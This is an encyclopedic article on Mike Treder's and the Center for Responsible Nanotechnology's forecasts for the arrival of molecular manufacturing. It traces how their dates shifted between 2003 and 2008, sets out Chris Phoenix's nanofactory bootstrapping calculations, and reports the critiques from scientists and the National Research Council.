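# Mike Treder's forecasts of when molecular manufacturing would arrive, and how they turned out

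## What Treder and his organisation predicted, and how the dates moved

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products that are exact to the atom by guiding molecules into chosen positions under computer control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", tiny self-contained machines that would build objects atom by atom. By the time of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he had turned to the nanofactory, a hypothetical desktop machine that would combine vast numbers of simpler devices, called fabricators, to make products of everyday size. Each fabricator would work by mechanosynthesis, pressing a molecular tool against a chosen site to make or break a chemical bond there. Nobody had built a fabricator or a nanofactory by 2003, when Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix began telling the public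 how soon to expect them.

The two men had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Treder, its executive director, was a writer and speaker who had studied biology and managed technology and communications companies, according to the conference site Global Catastrophic Risks. Phoenix, the director of research, held a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and wrote most of the technical papers. CRN was based in New York and funded by small grants and donations. The founders told Cascio (2006), a member of their own task force, in *Revolution in a Box* that it had no paid posts. CRN did no laboratory work. According to its home page in November 2007, its mission was to raise awareness of the technology, hasten the study of its effects and help write policy for its use. The same page described the next industrial revolution as "right around the corner".

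By then most people used the word "nanotechnology" more loosely, and governments and companies applied it to any work on a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), including coatings, particles and computer chips. Treder thought this work was valuable but expected it to have only gradual effects, and his predicted dates do not refer to it.

### What would count as arrival

The forecasts concern "exponential general-purpose molecular manufacturing", and both adjectives raise the bar.

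In exponential manufacturing, machines make more machines like themselves, so capacity keeps doubling. In a July 2005 talk, published as Treder (2006), he asked his audience to picture a car plant that copies itself overnight, after which both plants copy themselves. If every factory makes one copy a day, one factory becomes 2^n after n days, or just over a billion after thirty. Treder distinguished this from self-replication in the popular sense, because the factory would copy itself only on command.

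"General-purpose" means that one machine can make a wide range of products from design files, whereas an ordinary production line makes one material or device. The founders told Cascio that an early nanofactory should be able to make laptops, phones, cars and home appliances, but that medicines and food would come later. Medicines need too many different chemical reactions, and food contains water, whose small molecules would drift around and interfere with the machinery.

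Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, divided the development of such a machine into three milestones. He had presented an earlier version to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that February.

- Basic molecular manufacturing is digital control of precise molecular assembly: a computer decides which molecule goes where.
- Exponential molecular manufacturing is the use of such systems to build more such systems, which makes large quantities of product possible.
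- Integrated molecular manufacturing is the joining of countless tiny outputs into large products.

Phoenix thought researchers had almost reached the basic milestone. He pointed to a device Liao and Seeman had made of DNA, which assembled other DNA strands in an order the operator could choose. He also pointed to Oyabu's group in Japan, which had removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone but had not yet reported building patterns of several atoms.

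Phoenix's arithmetic shows why the basic milestone alone would be of little use for making goods. A scanning probe microscope senses a surface with a fine tip and can alter it. If one weighed two kilograms and placed ten carbon atoms a second, each with a mass of about 2 × 10^-26 kilograms, it would have to place 10^26 atoms to make its own weight of product. That would take 10^25 seconds, or some 300 million billion years. (Phoenix printed 10^26 seconds, a slip that does not affect the argument.) As a tool shrinks, its mass falls with the cube of its length and its speed rises roughly in inverse proportion to its length, so the rate at which it can produce its own mass grows as the inverse fourth power of its length. A tool a million times smaller, 100 nanometres across, would gain a factor of 10^24 and could make its own mass in seconds or minutes. It would have to carry out ten million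 operations a second, about ten times as many as the fastest known enzymes. The only practical way to make enough of these small tools would be with other small tools, which is why the exponential milestone is needed.

The integrated milestone poses different problems. Some parts will be faulty in a machine with trillions of them, so Phoenix proposed spares at every level. If each device has less than a 3% chance of failing, a group of eight with one spare is more reliable than a single device. The factory would also need a frame to hold its workstations, channels to carry off waste heat, and nanoscale computers to pass on instructions. He calculated that with all this in place, even a primitive nanofactory might build another twice its size in less than a day.

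An instrument that places atoms precisely, one at a time, therefore meets only the basic milestone. For Treder's forecasts to come true, at least the exponential milestone must be met. It is fair to require the integrated milestone too, because CRN nearly always spoke of nanofactories and finished goods.

### The forecasts from 2003 to 2006

In its founding statements, published early in 2003, CRN said that nanofactories "may be developed within a decade", as Treder (2008) recalled in *CRN at Five Years Old*. The word "may" makes this a claim about what was possible, which is hard to prove wrong.

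Phoenix was more definite that summer, but more cautious about the outer limit. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), written for the Federation of American Scientists, he saw "very little doubt" that the technology would come "within the next three decades", or by 2033, and said it might take as little as ten years.

In November Phoenix gave much earlier dates. The editor of a trade website interviewed him about his design for a primitive nanofactory, and *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003) contains his answers. "We expect that before 2015, someone will actually have done it," he said. He also said that it could first become possible "within this decade, certainly by 2020", and that someone would then do it almost at once. So in a few months the date by which he was nearly sure it would be done had moved about thirteen years earlier. The new design does not explain the change, since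 the summer article had already used it to argue that a nanofactory could follow the first working assembler in well under a year. Some of the difference may be due to the intended readers, because the article was written for people concerned with national policy and the interview was for enthusiasts. Neither text shows how he arrived at the dates.

Treder's own remarks were less precise. In October 2003, Nanotechnology Now quoted him as saying that an international body to oversee the technology might take twenty years to set up, and that advanced nanotechnology "could arrive sooner than that".

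By January 2005 CRN had settled on a standard forecast with three dates. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) wrote that exponential general-purpose molecular manufacturing appeared to be inevitable. He said it might be a reality by 2010, "likely will" be by 2015 and "almost certainly will" be by 2020. He added the condition "assuming the theory works" and said no one had yet found a problem with the theory. *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams* (Treder, 2005), an essay dated 1 April, repeated the dates and the word "inevitable" but omitted the condition. The forecast gives no numerical probabilities, but "likely" ordinarily means better than even and "almost certainly" leaves only a small chance of error, so missing the 2020 date would count most against it.

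In its technical work from the same weeks, CRN was far less sure about timing. In his March 2005 paper Phoenix warned that any estimate of the time and resources needed for a given approach "will necessarily be preliminary". He thought that a government or large company might launch an all-out project, but that nobody could estimate how likely this was without knowing more about what the work would require. The press release for the paper (Treder 2005, in *Molecular Manufacturing*) went out on 31 March, the day before the date on the *High Beams* essay. In it Treder called it urgent to gain "a better understanding of the timetable". In an undated conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix went further, writing that how long development will take "is not yet known". These statements are hard to reconcile with near-certainty about 2020. An organisation can hold a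 rough expectation and still want better studies, but "almost certainly" was too strong a phrase for a rough expectation.

Treder defended the dates in November 2006 in a short piece on forecasting, *Predicting the Future* (Treder, 2006). He was responding to predictions for the next fifty years that the magazine *New Scientist* had gathered from seventy scientists, and he advised readers to trust a prediction less the further ahead it looks. He believed that CRN's own projection, "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020", had "solid grounds", though he did not list them there, and he accepted that some people would disagree. He added that CRN "doesn't claim to predict the future, of course", but this disclaimer did little to qualify the dates, because he conceded only that real nanofactories might look and work quite differently from what people then expected, not that they might come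 decades late or not at all.

The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated* records that the period in dispute during Treder's speaking tour of Australia that year was fifteen years.

### The scenarios of 2007 and the revised dates

In January 2007 CRN announced a series of stories about worlds in which exponential general-purpose molecular manufacturing already existed. The announcement, IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007), set these worlds "circa 2020". (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Treder was a fellow.) More than fifty people from six continents took part, and CRN published eight scenarios that December. The introduction, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows*, presents them as aids to planning, not predictions. A government could test policies against all eight and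 keep those that held up in most.

The organisers gave the participants a single guideline, that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022. In the press release, which ScienceBlog carried as *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, Treder called this fifteen-year time frame "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous". The release added that some experts thought the technology might come "as early as 2020". Thirteen months earlier, Treder had defended 2020 as the year by which it would almost certainly exist. The change is the first clear sign that CRN's confidence had weakened, and it came before any announced change to the formula.

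One of the eight stories, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *A Goal Postponed*, departs even from the guideline. In it, no one has a nanofactory by 2022, because partial successes have drawn attention and money away from the goal. The story begins with real groups of the time. Zyvex, an American company, announces in 2011 that it can build flat structures on silicon with every atom in its planned place, and profitable sensors and circuits follow. Other researchers fold DNA into ever larger shapes, past one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) in 2011 and past a hundred microns in 2017. Officials of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, stretch the terms "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" to cover these achievements. By 2015 most scientists accept that molecular machines could one day build molecules, but the prospect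 bores them, since ordinary machines already make billion-atom structures at falling cost.

The characters who still want a nanofactory belong to a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration. Each delay reduces interest and funding, and the lack of funding causes further delay. They place carbon atoms on diamond by 2012 but don't build their first small chunk of diamond until 2018, and in 2020 they still cannot make a shape of a thousand atoms. In 2022 they announce a complete blueprint and ask for a few more years, but most people reply that they have heard it all before.

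The story is unusual among CRN's publications because the technology in it is physically possible but does not arrive. Treder and Phoenix had often argued that a nanofactory would be so valuable that someone would build one almost as soon as it was possible. In the story, no one does, because cheaper and less ambitious methods satisfy the people with money. CRN published the story as one of eight possibilities and did not assign it a probability.

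The formal revision followed in February 2008, in Treder's review of CRN's first five years. He reported that CRN had "recently" changed its projection.

| Degree of confidence | Standard formula (in use by January 2005) | Revised formula (reported February 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| "might become a reality" | by 2010 | by 2010 to 2015 |
| "likely", later "more plausibly" | by 2015 | by 2015 to 2020 |
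| "almost certainly" | by 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

Treder described this as a shift of approximately five years. The later end of each range is about five years after the old date, but the earlier end is the old date itself, so the revision could mean a delay of anything from nothing to five years. The wording of the middle line also became weaker. The last date was fifteen years away in January 2005 and nearly seventeen years away in February 2008.

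Treder gave no reason for the change. In the review he mentioned no failed experiment, missed milestone or shortage of funds. He wrote of "remarkable progress" since 2002 and judged that CRN and its allies had apparently won the argument over whether the technology was feasible. He also wrote that mainstream scientists had brought their expectations forward, from "never" to around 2030, and he took the narrowing gap as a good sign. That does not explain why CRN moved its own dates back while it saw progress speeding up.

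### After 2008

Treder appears to have made no later public statement that revises, defends or disowns the dates. Phoenix made one substantial later statement on timing, in a conversation with the researcher Nick Beckstead for an inquiry into catastrophic risks. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), do not mention CRN's old forecasts. Phoenix now discussed the timing of two possible routes separately. He said a secret government programme on the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project might need as few as ten years from its start. In 2003 he had given Rawstern a figure of four or five years for a first fabricator. He thought an open community of hobbyists and academics, given a well-planned push, had a reasonable chance of building molecular tools at the scale of a cubic micron within five years. These tools would not be exponential, and he did not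 expect this route to lead to a nanofactory soon, because that would take too many resources and too much coordination.

The formula that CRN had given the public named calendar years and called the outcome inevitable, whereas the date in this 2014 forecast depended on whether anyone had begun. Phoenix estimated that about $1 million a year was being spent on the field, assuming that no secret project existed. On that assumption, a programme starting the next day would have finished in August 2024 at the earliest, a few months before 2025, the last year in the revised formula. The one reversal of his earlier views in the notes concerned safety. He had come to think the hobbyist route less dangerous than the government one.

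## Why Treder thought it was near and preparation urgent

CRN's founders gave their dates without a derivation, but they argued at length that molecular manufacturing was close and that governments should prepare for it. Their case comes down to four claims:

1. Someone can build a first fabricator soon.
2. A nanofactory will follow within weeks or months.
3. Nanofactories will then copy themselves and spread.
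4. Policy made after the breakthrough will come too late, so governments must make it beforehand.

Phoenix supplied most of the technical argument, and Treder made most of the public case for early policy. Only the claim about the first fabricator matters much for predicting when molecular manufacturing would arrive. The claims about nanofactories are about how abrupt the change would be once a fabricator existed, and they could be true even if nobody built one for a century.

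### Building a first fabricator

Phoenix was making estimates before CRN existed. In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, Phoenix (2002) wrote that it was "impossible to give a sensible timeline" for an assembler because the timing depended more on politics than on technology, but he gave estimates anyway. He thought a government that spent a few billion dollars and employed 10,000 or more researchers might succeed in five to eight years. A company would wait until it could expect to succeed in under three years for $100 million. Offering to "pull a number out of the air", he guessed that the supporting technologies would take ten years to mature and that it would take five more before anyone made a convincing business case.

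He ended by forecasting that molecular manufacturing would arrive perhaps in less than ten years, likely in fifteen, and almost certainly within thirty. CRN's public formula of January 2005 has the same three steps in nearly the same wording, but its last date is 2020, while thirty years from 2002 is 2032. The resemblance suggests that the formula came from this essay, though neither founder said so. If it did, CRN's "likely" date was based partly on an admitted guess.

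Phoenix's later estimates of what a determined project would need appear below with the first one.

| Where he gave the estimate | Project starts | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, July 2002 | 2002 | five to eight years | a few billion dollars |
| Federation of American Scientists, summer 2003 | 2003 | several years | perhaps billions of dollars |
| The same article | about 2013 | not given | perhaps $100 million |
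| Rawstern, November 2003 | 2003 | four or five years for a fabricator, three more months for a nanofactory | billions of dollars |
| The same interview | 2010 | three years | well under a billion dollars |
| GiveWell, August 2014 | any date | ten years at the least | not given |

Treder expected the task to become easier as tools improved. He told Rawstern that by 2010 computers would be at least four times faster, scanning probe microscopes would be much more capable, and optical microscopes might show parts a few nanometres across. He thought that once the price fell below a billion dollars, companies as well as governments could afford the project, and that the reward was so large that someone would attempt it.

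These grounds are weaker than they look. Better microscopes and faster computers make each experiment easier, but they don't show how many experiments remain, which a forecast also needs. In the same interview, Phoenix called the theory of building fabricators "still pretty embryonic". By 2014, after eleven years of better tools, his shortest estimate had roughly doubled.

The argument from incentives is flawed because a prize attracts only people who think they can win it. Phoenix wrote in 2002 that research could slip by years or even decades if the wrong people decided assemblers were impossible. According to GiveWell's notes, he later said that scientists in the field had faced limits on their careers since the mid-1990s. Some colleagues doubted the technology was possible, and leaders of the nanotechnology industry worried that talk of its risks would cost them public money. This obstacle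 therefore already existed when he gave his shortest estimates.

CRN also cited laboratory results to support its case. In March 2005 Phoenix claimed that the basic milestone was almost reached, citing the DNA device, Oyabu's silicon work, and experiments by Aono and Hersam. Aono had moved single silicon atoms about in a crystal and automated the process to make flat patterns. Hersam had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon at room temperature. The silicon work relied on microscopes vastly larger than anything they made, whereas a fabricator would be a complete machine about 200 nanometres across, able to build others like it. Phoenix acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out and verified a full set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes in a solid such as diamond. He thought polymers, chain molecules such as DNA, might offer a shorter way.

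Phoenix's own design work shows how hard the diamond version would be. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), he used as his model an assembler proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, with perhaps half a billion atoms. Its gas-tight shell alone would have 25 million, and one atom out of place there could let in contaminants and ruin the work inside. He concluded that the error rate would have to be better than one in 25 million and probably close to one in a billion. In October 2003, a month before he gave Rawstern his estimate of four or five years, he wrote in an appendix to the paper that laboratory demonstrations "have not yet approached the capability of building complex parts". According to the Foresight Institute's *Limited expensive nanofactories*, CRN compared the complexity of an assembler to that of a Space Shuttle.

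CRN continued to collect signs that the goal was near. In *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing*, Bradbury passed on a release from Treder about a new study in which Phoenix described two ways to make the first tools with existing technology. Phoenix called the development "relatively straightforward". When Rawstern interviewed both founders early in 2006, their examples of progress included RepRap, a project to build a machine that prints plastic parts for copies of itself. RepRap illustrates self-copying, but it works in molten plastic and cannot control single molecules.

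In 2007 CRN pointed to a technology roadmap, a call from the US National Research Council for experiments, and a request for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, all listed in Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*. ScienceBlog's *British breakthrough highlights nanotech policy gap* adds a set of British projects that their designers hoped to complete in three to five years. These plans and invitations to do research were fair evidence of growing interest, but they could not show that a fabricator was a few years away.

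### From one fabricator to a nanofactory

The claim that a nanofactory would follow quickly rests on a calculation in Phoenix's 2003 design paper. In his factory, each fabricator makes one block 200 nanometres wide per production cycle. Small cranes join eight blocks into one twice as wide, then eight of those into a larger one, and so on up to a 10.5-centimetre cube weighing up to 4 kilograms. The basic unit, a "production module", holds a computer and 13,122 fabricators, of which 8,192 work at any time and the rest are spares. A full factory has 2^44 modules, about 18 trillion, but weighs less than 10 kilograms because it is mostly empty space.

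Bootstrapping starts with a single fabricator, and each device builds another with twice its capacity.

| Stage | Doublings | Cycles for each | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fabricator to 4,096 (2^12) | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| First production module | none | none | 3 |
| One module to a full factory (2^44 modules) | 44 | 5 | 220 |
| Whole process | 56 | | 247 |

The early doublings are quick because the devices are simple sheets of fabricators, without spares or computers. A sheet takes two cycles to make a double layer, which unfolds into a sheet of twice the area. The later devices include walls, cranes, computers and spares, and weigh about twice as much as they can produce in one cycle, so they need four or five cycles to build something twice their size. They need another cycle to replace blocks damaged by background radiation.

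At three hours a cycle, 247 cycles take 741 hours, or about 31 days. Phoenix allowed for 250 to 300, since some doublings might take six cycles, and put the minimum at about 40 days.

Phoenix derived the three-hour figure from Merkle's calculation that his own assembler would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. That assembler's speed was limited by the pressure pulses that carried its instructions through a fluid. Phoenix's fabricators would receive their instructions directly, which he thought would make them ten times faster. He called the result "plausible, though not defensible". The total bootstrapping time depends on this figure. It would be less than three days at fifteen minutes a cycle, which Merkle thought might be possible with care, and eight months at one day a cycle.

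A more serious condition is that every design must work the first time. Phoenix stated this condition, and he wrote in his introduction that nobody could estimate the real bootstrapping time with any certainty. Yet he told Rawstern to expect the nanofactory about three months after the fabricator. Subtracting the fabrication time leaves 50 to 60 days to debug nearly 60 successive devices, or about a day each. If each device needed a month, the process would take almost five years. Phoenix answered that most of the later devices repeat one design at a larger size and would need little new engineering. He added that when a machine takes hours to build, its makers can test and correct it almost like software.

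In September 2004 a blogger who writes as selenite0, and whom Phoenix called Karl, published a critique of the design. He thought it could be made to work but could not copy itself or bootstrap anywhere near as fast as claimed. Phoenix replied point by point, and Karl answered him.

- **Power and cooling.** A factory running at full speed would draw about 200 kilowatts and give off the same amount as heat. Phoenix agreed that it would need "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he had not calculated. Karl replied that a new factory is useless until it has its own power and cooling, so copying the factory itself would take up only a small part of the time.
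- **Moving the blocks.** Phoenix had allowed a few seconds to carry blocks through the factory. Karl calculated 23 minutes, even with many cranes working at once. This does little damage, since 23 minutes in each of 247 cycles adds only about four days.
- **Faults.** Phoenix thought mechanical failures either extremely unlikely or open to debugging. Karl expected contaminated raw material, stray reactive molecules and broken fragments, and argued that a reliable machine has to cope with errors when they happen.
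- **Simulation.** Phoenix believed that engineers could design the nanofactory before anyone had a fabricator, by simulating the parts and leaving generous margins. Karl answered that simulations cannot reveal "unknown unknowns", which he considered the biggest problem in any new technology.

Karl's point about simulation is the strongest, because it bears directly on the condition that everything works the first time, and Phoenix had no data from a working fabricator to answer it with. Margins help less against an effect nobody has thought of than when engineers know what might vary.

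In a 2014 conversation with GiveWell, Phoenix described a slower transition. He said that hobbyists, most likely working with self-assembling DNA, might stay at the micron scale for five to ten years. The need for strong and conductive materials could hold back exponential manufacturing in particular. His 2003 calculation includes no such delay because it starts with a fabricator that can already build every part in diamond.

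Phoenix wrote in the 2003 paper that he was not addressing how difficult that fabricator would be to make. His calculation therefore gives some support to the claim that molecular manufacturing would arrive suddenly, but almost none to the claim that it would arrive early. It could affect the date only by attracting funding, since a fabricator that leads quickly to a nanofactory is worth more and governments and companies have more reason to pay for it. Phoenix made this argument in CRN's press release on the paper, but it has the same weakness as the argument from incentives, because investors must first believe that someone can build the fabricator.

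### How fast nanofactories would spread

In the same release, *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder said that each tabletop factory "could make ten thousand more pretty quickly". By Phoenix's figures, a factory can copy itself in three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. One factory working alone would need more than ten years to make ten thousand copies. If the copies also copy themselves, it takes fourteen doublings, or about a week.

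The supply of electricity would limit this growth well before every household had a nanofactory. Phoenix calculated that a one-gigawatt power plant could power the production of about 12,000 nanofactories a day. If the number of factories doubled every day, as Treder pictured, there would be a billion after thirty days, half of them made on the last day. Making that half billion would take the whole output of about 45,000 such plants. Phoenix told Karl that building thousands of nanofactories would require a new source of power, and he had solar collectors in mind. By his estimate, four square miles of collectors would replace one plant, so the last day's production would need 180,000 square miles, more than the area of California. Growth could then go only as fast as people could find land and install equipment. Raw materials might slow it further, and Phoenix wrote that nobody could estimate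 their cost or availability without a fabricator design.

The dangers that worried Treder required far fewer machines. He told the press in 2003 that nanofactories "can't run amok, but the people using them might". Treder (2006) pointed out in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production* that a small nanofactory can build a larger one, so someone could carry one the size of a penny into a country that had banned them and use it to make others. He feared an arms race that would never settle into a nuclear-style stalemate, because countries could add to their arsenals "by the billions within a few days". That figure ignores the same limits on power and materials, but a few thousand factories held by one government might still upset a military balance.

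### Making policy before the breakthrough

Treder made his clearest case for early policy in June 2005. The chemical company DuPont, the campaign group Environmental Defense and the advisory firm Lux Research had all called for more study of nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, and there was talk of giving such work 10% of government nanotechnology budgets. In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder (2005) replied that this would cover only half of the important risks, because it omitted molecular manufacturing. He said that before that technology arrived, people would have to understand the risks, make policy, and design and then create institutions, including at the international level, "where things move slowly". He thought this could easily take twenty years, while the technology might come in ten or fifteen.

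By these figures, institutions begun that month would be ready in 2025, five to ten years too late. Treder took this as a reason to hurry, though it could equally suggest that the plan was unworkable. In his February 2008 review, he conceded that having policy in place first was "arguably unachievable", but he still thought the demand worth repeating because it drew attention to how disruptive the technology could be.

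Treder argued that policy made too late would fail. In the 2006 article he wrote that a rule made in haste to fix one problem could make another worse, and that police, businesses and advocates of free information would want incompatible things. He preferred a single international development programme, with agreements in force before the technology existed. Secret development would shorten the warning further. Phoenix had argued in 2002 that an assembler project would be easier to hide than a nuclear one, because it would need neither uranium nor a huge industrial plant.

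The case for urgency depends less on the 40-day calculation than it first appears. Phoenix told selenite0 that even a year would not be enough time to make policy, and if institutions take twenty years to build, a five-year gap between fabricator and nanofactory would not be enough either. The twenty-year figure therefore matters a good deal, but Treder did not break it down or defend it. Acting very early also has a drawback. CRN's main safeguard was to build restrictions into every nanofactory so that it would make only approved products, and engineers cannot test such restrictions until a nanofactory exists.

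In the 2008 review, Treder distinguished between saying that nanofactories will come someday and saying that they will come soon. He wrote that CRN had based its appeals on the need for immediate action, and that unless it could establish this urgency, its other positions might be "considered only of academic interest", at least for a long time. CRN's policy work therefore depended on the claim about the first fabricator, for which it had the weakest evidence.

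The case for preparation did not require early arrival to be likely. People insure against unlikely events, and preparation is likewise worth its cost if the chance of early arrival, multiplied by the harm that preparation would prevent, exceeds that cost. If a programme of studies costs $10 million and the chance of arrival within twenty years is 1%, the studies are worth funding if they would prevent more than $1 billion of harm, a small sum compared with the damage from a war or the collapse of several industries. The founders sometimes argued this way. In their conference abstract, Treder and Phoenix called for urgent studies because nobody knew how long development would take. In *Underrating the Mid-Range*, Treder (2008) asked companies, governments and large charities to examine the risks of the next five to twenty years, and gave no date for a nanofactory.

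The argument that even a small chance justifies preparation has limits. It supports cheap, reversible steps, such as studies and monitoring laboratory progress, much more easily than a treaty organisation or worldwide restrictions on manufacturing. Other unlikely dangers also compete for the same money and attention. And governments that expected to have several years to respond after the first fabricator appeared could reasonably leave the expensive preparations until then.

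## What scientists and other advocates expected at the time

In September 2006 Treder lectured in nine cities in New Zealand, then spoke in Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra. According to his talk abstract, in ScienceBlog's *The Future of Nanotechnology* (2006), the world was perhaps "less than 15 years away" from cheap, computer-controlled fabrication of complete products exact to the atom. In Melbourne he told a gathering of scientists that this was the biggest challenge humanity had ever faced. According to *Next up* (2006), a report by the news agency ANI, he said that people might make a car at home for a couple of hundred dollars, and that someone could fill a suitcase overnight with billions of flying robots carrying toxins.

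The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported Treder's claim as desktop nanofactories "within 15 years", or by September 2021, about a year after CRN's "almost certainly" date. He was sometimes more careful. In CRN's account of the tour, ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology's Radical Future*, he said that "no one knows for sure how soon all this will happen", but that it would be sooner than most people realised. Two months later he again defended 2020 as almost certain.

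### Four scientists reply

The ABC asked four specialists what they thought, and the Foresight Institute reprinted their answers.

Peter Binks of Nanotechnology Victoria, which had sponsored Treder's visit, said his organisation did not "yet buy into the idea" of a desktop factory but did not dismiss it either. He saw many technical hurdles. William Price, professor of nanotechnology at the University of Western Sydney, thought such factories might be possible, but not within fifteen years. Chennupati Jagadish, whose research network was another sponsor, called fifteen years "probably too optimistic" and suggested 30 or 40 (2036 to 2046), if it happened at all.

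Ned Seeman of New York University was the bluntest, calling the suggestion "wildly optimistic" because nobody had demonstrated most of the basic principles, let alone in a desktop machine. He did not rule the technology out, but the only period he mentioned was a hundred years, after which "anything is possible". His opinion deserves particular weight because he had helped build the DNA device that Phoenix cited in March 2005 as a sign that the basic milestone was close.

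The four people the journalist chose are a small sample, and the article gives no calculations behind their estimates. But two of them spoke for sponsors of the tour, so the group was not made up of obvious opponents. None of the four accepted the fifteen-year date, as readers of the article could see.

### The National Research Council's review

A few days after Treder's last lecture, the National Research Council published a much more thorough assessment, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Congress had asked whether materials and devices could be made by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules jostle about until they settle into a stable arrangement, without a machine to place them. The council's committee judged the method feasible for materials and simple devices but unsuited to very complex ones, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If one join in a million goes wrong,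 about 37% of objects with a million joins will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with ten million.

The committee then went beyond its brief and considered machines that would place molecules mechanically, as Drexler and CRN proposed. To make large objects, these machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had published calculations suggesting that they could achieve all three. The committee did not find an error in the calculations, but it found feasibility hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. The necessary tools existed only as computer models, and a model that shows a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added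 that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to try to predict them.

It compared the proposals to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. The comparison is favorable because Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite did not fly until 1957.

The committee did offer one rough date for a less ambitious technology, patterning chips at the scale of single atoms. Chip factories were then making features 90 nanometres wide. If the smallest feature kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee warned that many unpredictable factors could change this estimate.

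The National Academies committee advised funding researchers who could produce experiments that tested the models. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Christine Peterson welcomed this advice on behalf of the Foresight Institute, which had promoted Drexler's ideas since 1986, and called the review "quite good" by Washington's standards. CRN later counted the advice among its signs of progress, but the committee wanted experiments because the evidence for a forecast did not yet exist. CRN almost certainly knew this, since Phoenix had presented his milestones at the committee's workshop.

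### Richard Jones's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield. He supported a British research programme on molecular manufacturing worth about $1.7 million, and he accepted that Drexler's *Nanosystems* broke no obvious physical law. But in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a December 2004 post on his blog, Soft Machines, he quoted CRN's statement that a fabricator within a decade was plausible. He called that timeline "highly implausible" even if scientists already understood all the underlying science, which he thought they were very far from doing.

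At a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005, published by Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) in *Nanotechnology*, he responded to the advocates' favourite argument, that living cells prove nanoscale machines can work. He agreed that they do, but said cells work on different principles from Drexler's gears and bearings. Ordinary machines follow Newton's law, F = ma, in which force equals mass times acceleration. Inside a cell, inertia hardly matters, and the equation is closer to F = γv + R, where γ is a friction coefficient, v is velocity and R is the random force from collisions with surrounding molecules. Biological machines are floppy and use these collisions to move and change shape, whereas Drexler's designs rely on stiff materials to resist them.

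John Storrs Hall, an engineer on the other side of the debate, answered that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, contains a shaft and an electric motor. He took this as evidence that mechanical engineering suits the nanoscale particularly well. Jones had already limited his claim to warm, wet surroundings and said that a high vacuum near absolute zero would impose different constraints. Jones's argument therefore counts more against robots in the bloodstream than against CRN's nanofactory, which would work in a sealed, dry space.

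That December he published a list that did apply to the factory, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

1. Small diamond parts may not keep their shape. Surface atoms tend to rearrange, and some tiny diamond clusters have a coat of graphite-like carbon.
2. At room temperature every part shakes and flexes, which may spoil the close fit that gears need.
3. Friction may produce too much heat. Where Jones could compare Drexler's friction estimates with simulations, the estimates were much too low.
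4. Drexler had only sketched the electric motor, without choosing its materials.
5. The machinery needs an extremely clean vacuum but must also take in raw material. Nobody had designed a valve that would admit one kind of molecule and keep out all water and oxygen.
6. Nobody had a concrete plan for getting from existing tools to the first machine.

The sixth challenge matters most for the dates, because engineers could solve the other five on paper and still not know how long the work would take. Jones wrote that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies and look again in two years. A comment below the post, evidently his, called a fifteen-year timeline "simply not credible", whether or not the technology proved feasible.

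Brian Wang, a technology blogger who supported the idea, replied by citing a new simulation by Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and researchers at Zyvex. In it, a molecular tool reliably placed pairs of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature. Jones welcomed the work but said it did not show that gears would be stable, either during construction or once finished. He recalled that the Nottingham physicist Laurence Eaves, after hearing advocates say that one problem after another was no showstopper, had said, "But I don't see any show-starters."

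### "Research challenges, not showstoppers"

Jones reached a wider audience in June 2008 with *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, an article for engineers (Jones 2008). He wrote that existing nanotechnology projects were unlikely to bring about the future that transhumanists hoped for, "not in the next century, anyway". That future included robots that repair cells and upload minds, so the remark is not a forecast for nanofactories. His central point was the narrower one that "we have no idea" whether complex, rigid machines can survive at the nanoscale, as an extract reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* shows. He thought such machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a cold vacuum.

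This last step is weak, because the post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* contains the obvious reply that a desktop factory could keep its interior cold and airless.

In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Freitas and Merkle answered that several of Jones's points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They said that gears would sit inside sealed housings, that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms cap the loose bonds at the surface, and that well-designed surfaces can slide with very little friction. They also objected to his reference to fifteen years of intense research, saying there had been none on diamond nanomachines.

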